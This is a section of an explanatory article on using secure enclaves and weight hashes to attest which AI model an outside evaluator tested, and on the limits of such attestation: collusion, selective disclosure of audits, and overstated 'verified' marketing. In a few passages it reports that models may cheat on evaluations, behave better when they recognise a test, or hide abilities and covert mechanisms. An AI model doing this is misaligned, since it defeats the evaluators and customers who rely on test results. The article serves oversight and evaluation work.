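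Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test. That is a concern after the memory attacks of 2025, which require the kind of physical access to the server that a cloud company has. The pilot still protects evaluators' prompts better than an ordinary API, where Google would receive them in plain text.

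### Why identity matters to an evaluator, and what it can't fix

An outside evaluation is useful to customers only if the developer serves them the model the evaluator tested. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which one lab tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. A weight hash beside the score would let customers check whether they were getting the tested version and help researchers confirm which model they had studied. These checks are probably the best reason to attest a model's identity.

 

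The signatures don't stop a developer from choosing which results to publish. Imamura warns that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. With 500 randomly chosen questions and a true accuracy of 51.4 percent, the standard error of the score is

√(0.514 × 0.486 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. A developer that ran 20 such audits, each with new questions, could expect its best score to be about 4 points too high, and its attestation would be genuine. Imamura advises customers to specify the audit they require. Fixing the questions in advance would remove most of the benefit of trying again. Imamura's own prototype audits a Python script, not a model.

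The test may be poor. The US standards institute NIST warns that models may find new ways to cheat on evaluations, and recommends reading the transcripts. Reviewers can't do this if the enclave releases only a total, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design. In Google's pilot, AVERI's staff judged the outputs themselves.

A model might also recognise a test and behave better during it, or hide what it can do. The weight hashes would still match, because the same weights can behave differently in testing and in normal use. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that testing only a model's answers can't reliably detect suppressed abilities or covert mechanisms. It proposes letting evaluators study the model's internal calculations inside an enclave, with limits on what they can take out.

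Pour Demain has tried this kind of audit on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that confidential mode slowed the audit by 33 to 38 percent, but ordinary use by only 5 to 7 percent. The audit slowed more because the inspection tool makes the CPU send the GPU its instructions one at a time, and encryption delays each exchange. The trial shows that auditors can get this kind of access, but not that they would find hidden behaviour.

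### When "verified" sounds like "correct"

Some companies describe their evidence as if it covered the quality of the answer. Chainlink's *Verifiable Inference in Artificial Intelligence* states that verifiable inference "ensures AI outputs are accurate and trustworthy". Schnabl and colleagues' results contradict that, since their model could be fully attested and still fail almost half of a test. Lagrange, which sells cryptographic proofs, promises "proving the correctness of AI outputs", but says the proof shows that an output came from running the model on a given input. Cryptographers call a computation "correct" if it followed the program, while a doctor reading the same word would probably take it to mean that the summary is right.

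Other wording overstates even what is technically verified. OpenGradient's documentation says its enclaves verify "that inference was executed correctly", and its *Verify Attestation* page offers to confirm that a response "was produced inside that attested enclave". For a closed model such as Claude, however, the answer comes from Anthropic's unattested servers. Phala's product page labels NEAR AI's use of its service "zk inference" ("zk" is short for zero-knowledge), but the evidence it describes is hardware quotes and signed receipts.

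McCann-Sayles and Verma write that attestation can answer the question "is the system doing what it claims?" This is true if the claim is that a particular program is running, but checking a claim that the system writes reliable medical summaries requires testing the summaries.

Trask and colleagues hope that checking an attestation will eventually be as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. The padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, so a fraudulent shop can have one too. A similar badge on the clinic's summary could accurately read "Llama 3.3 70B, weights checked", but the wording "Verified summary" would encourage a doctor to skip reading the letter.
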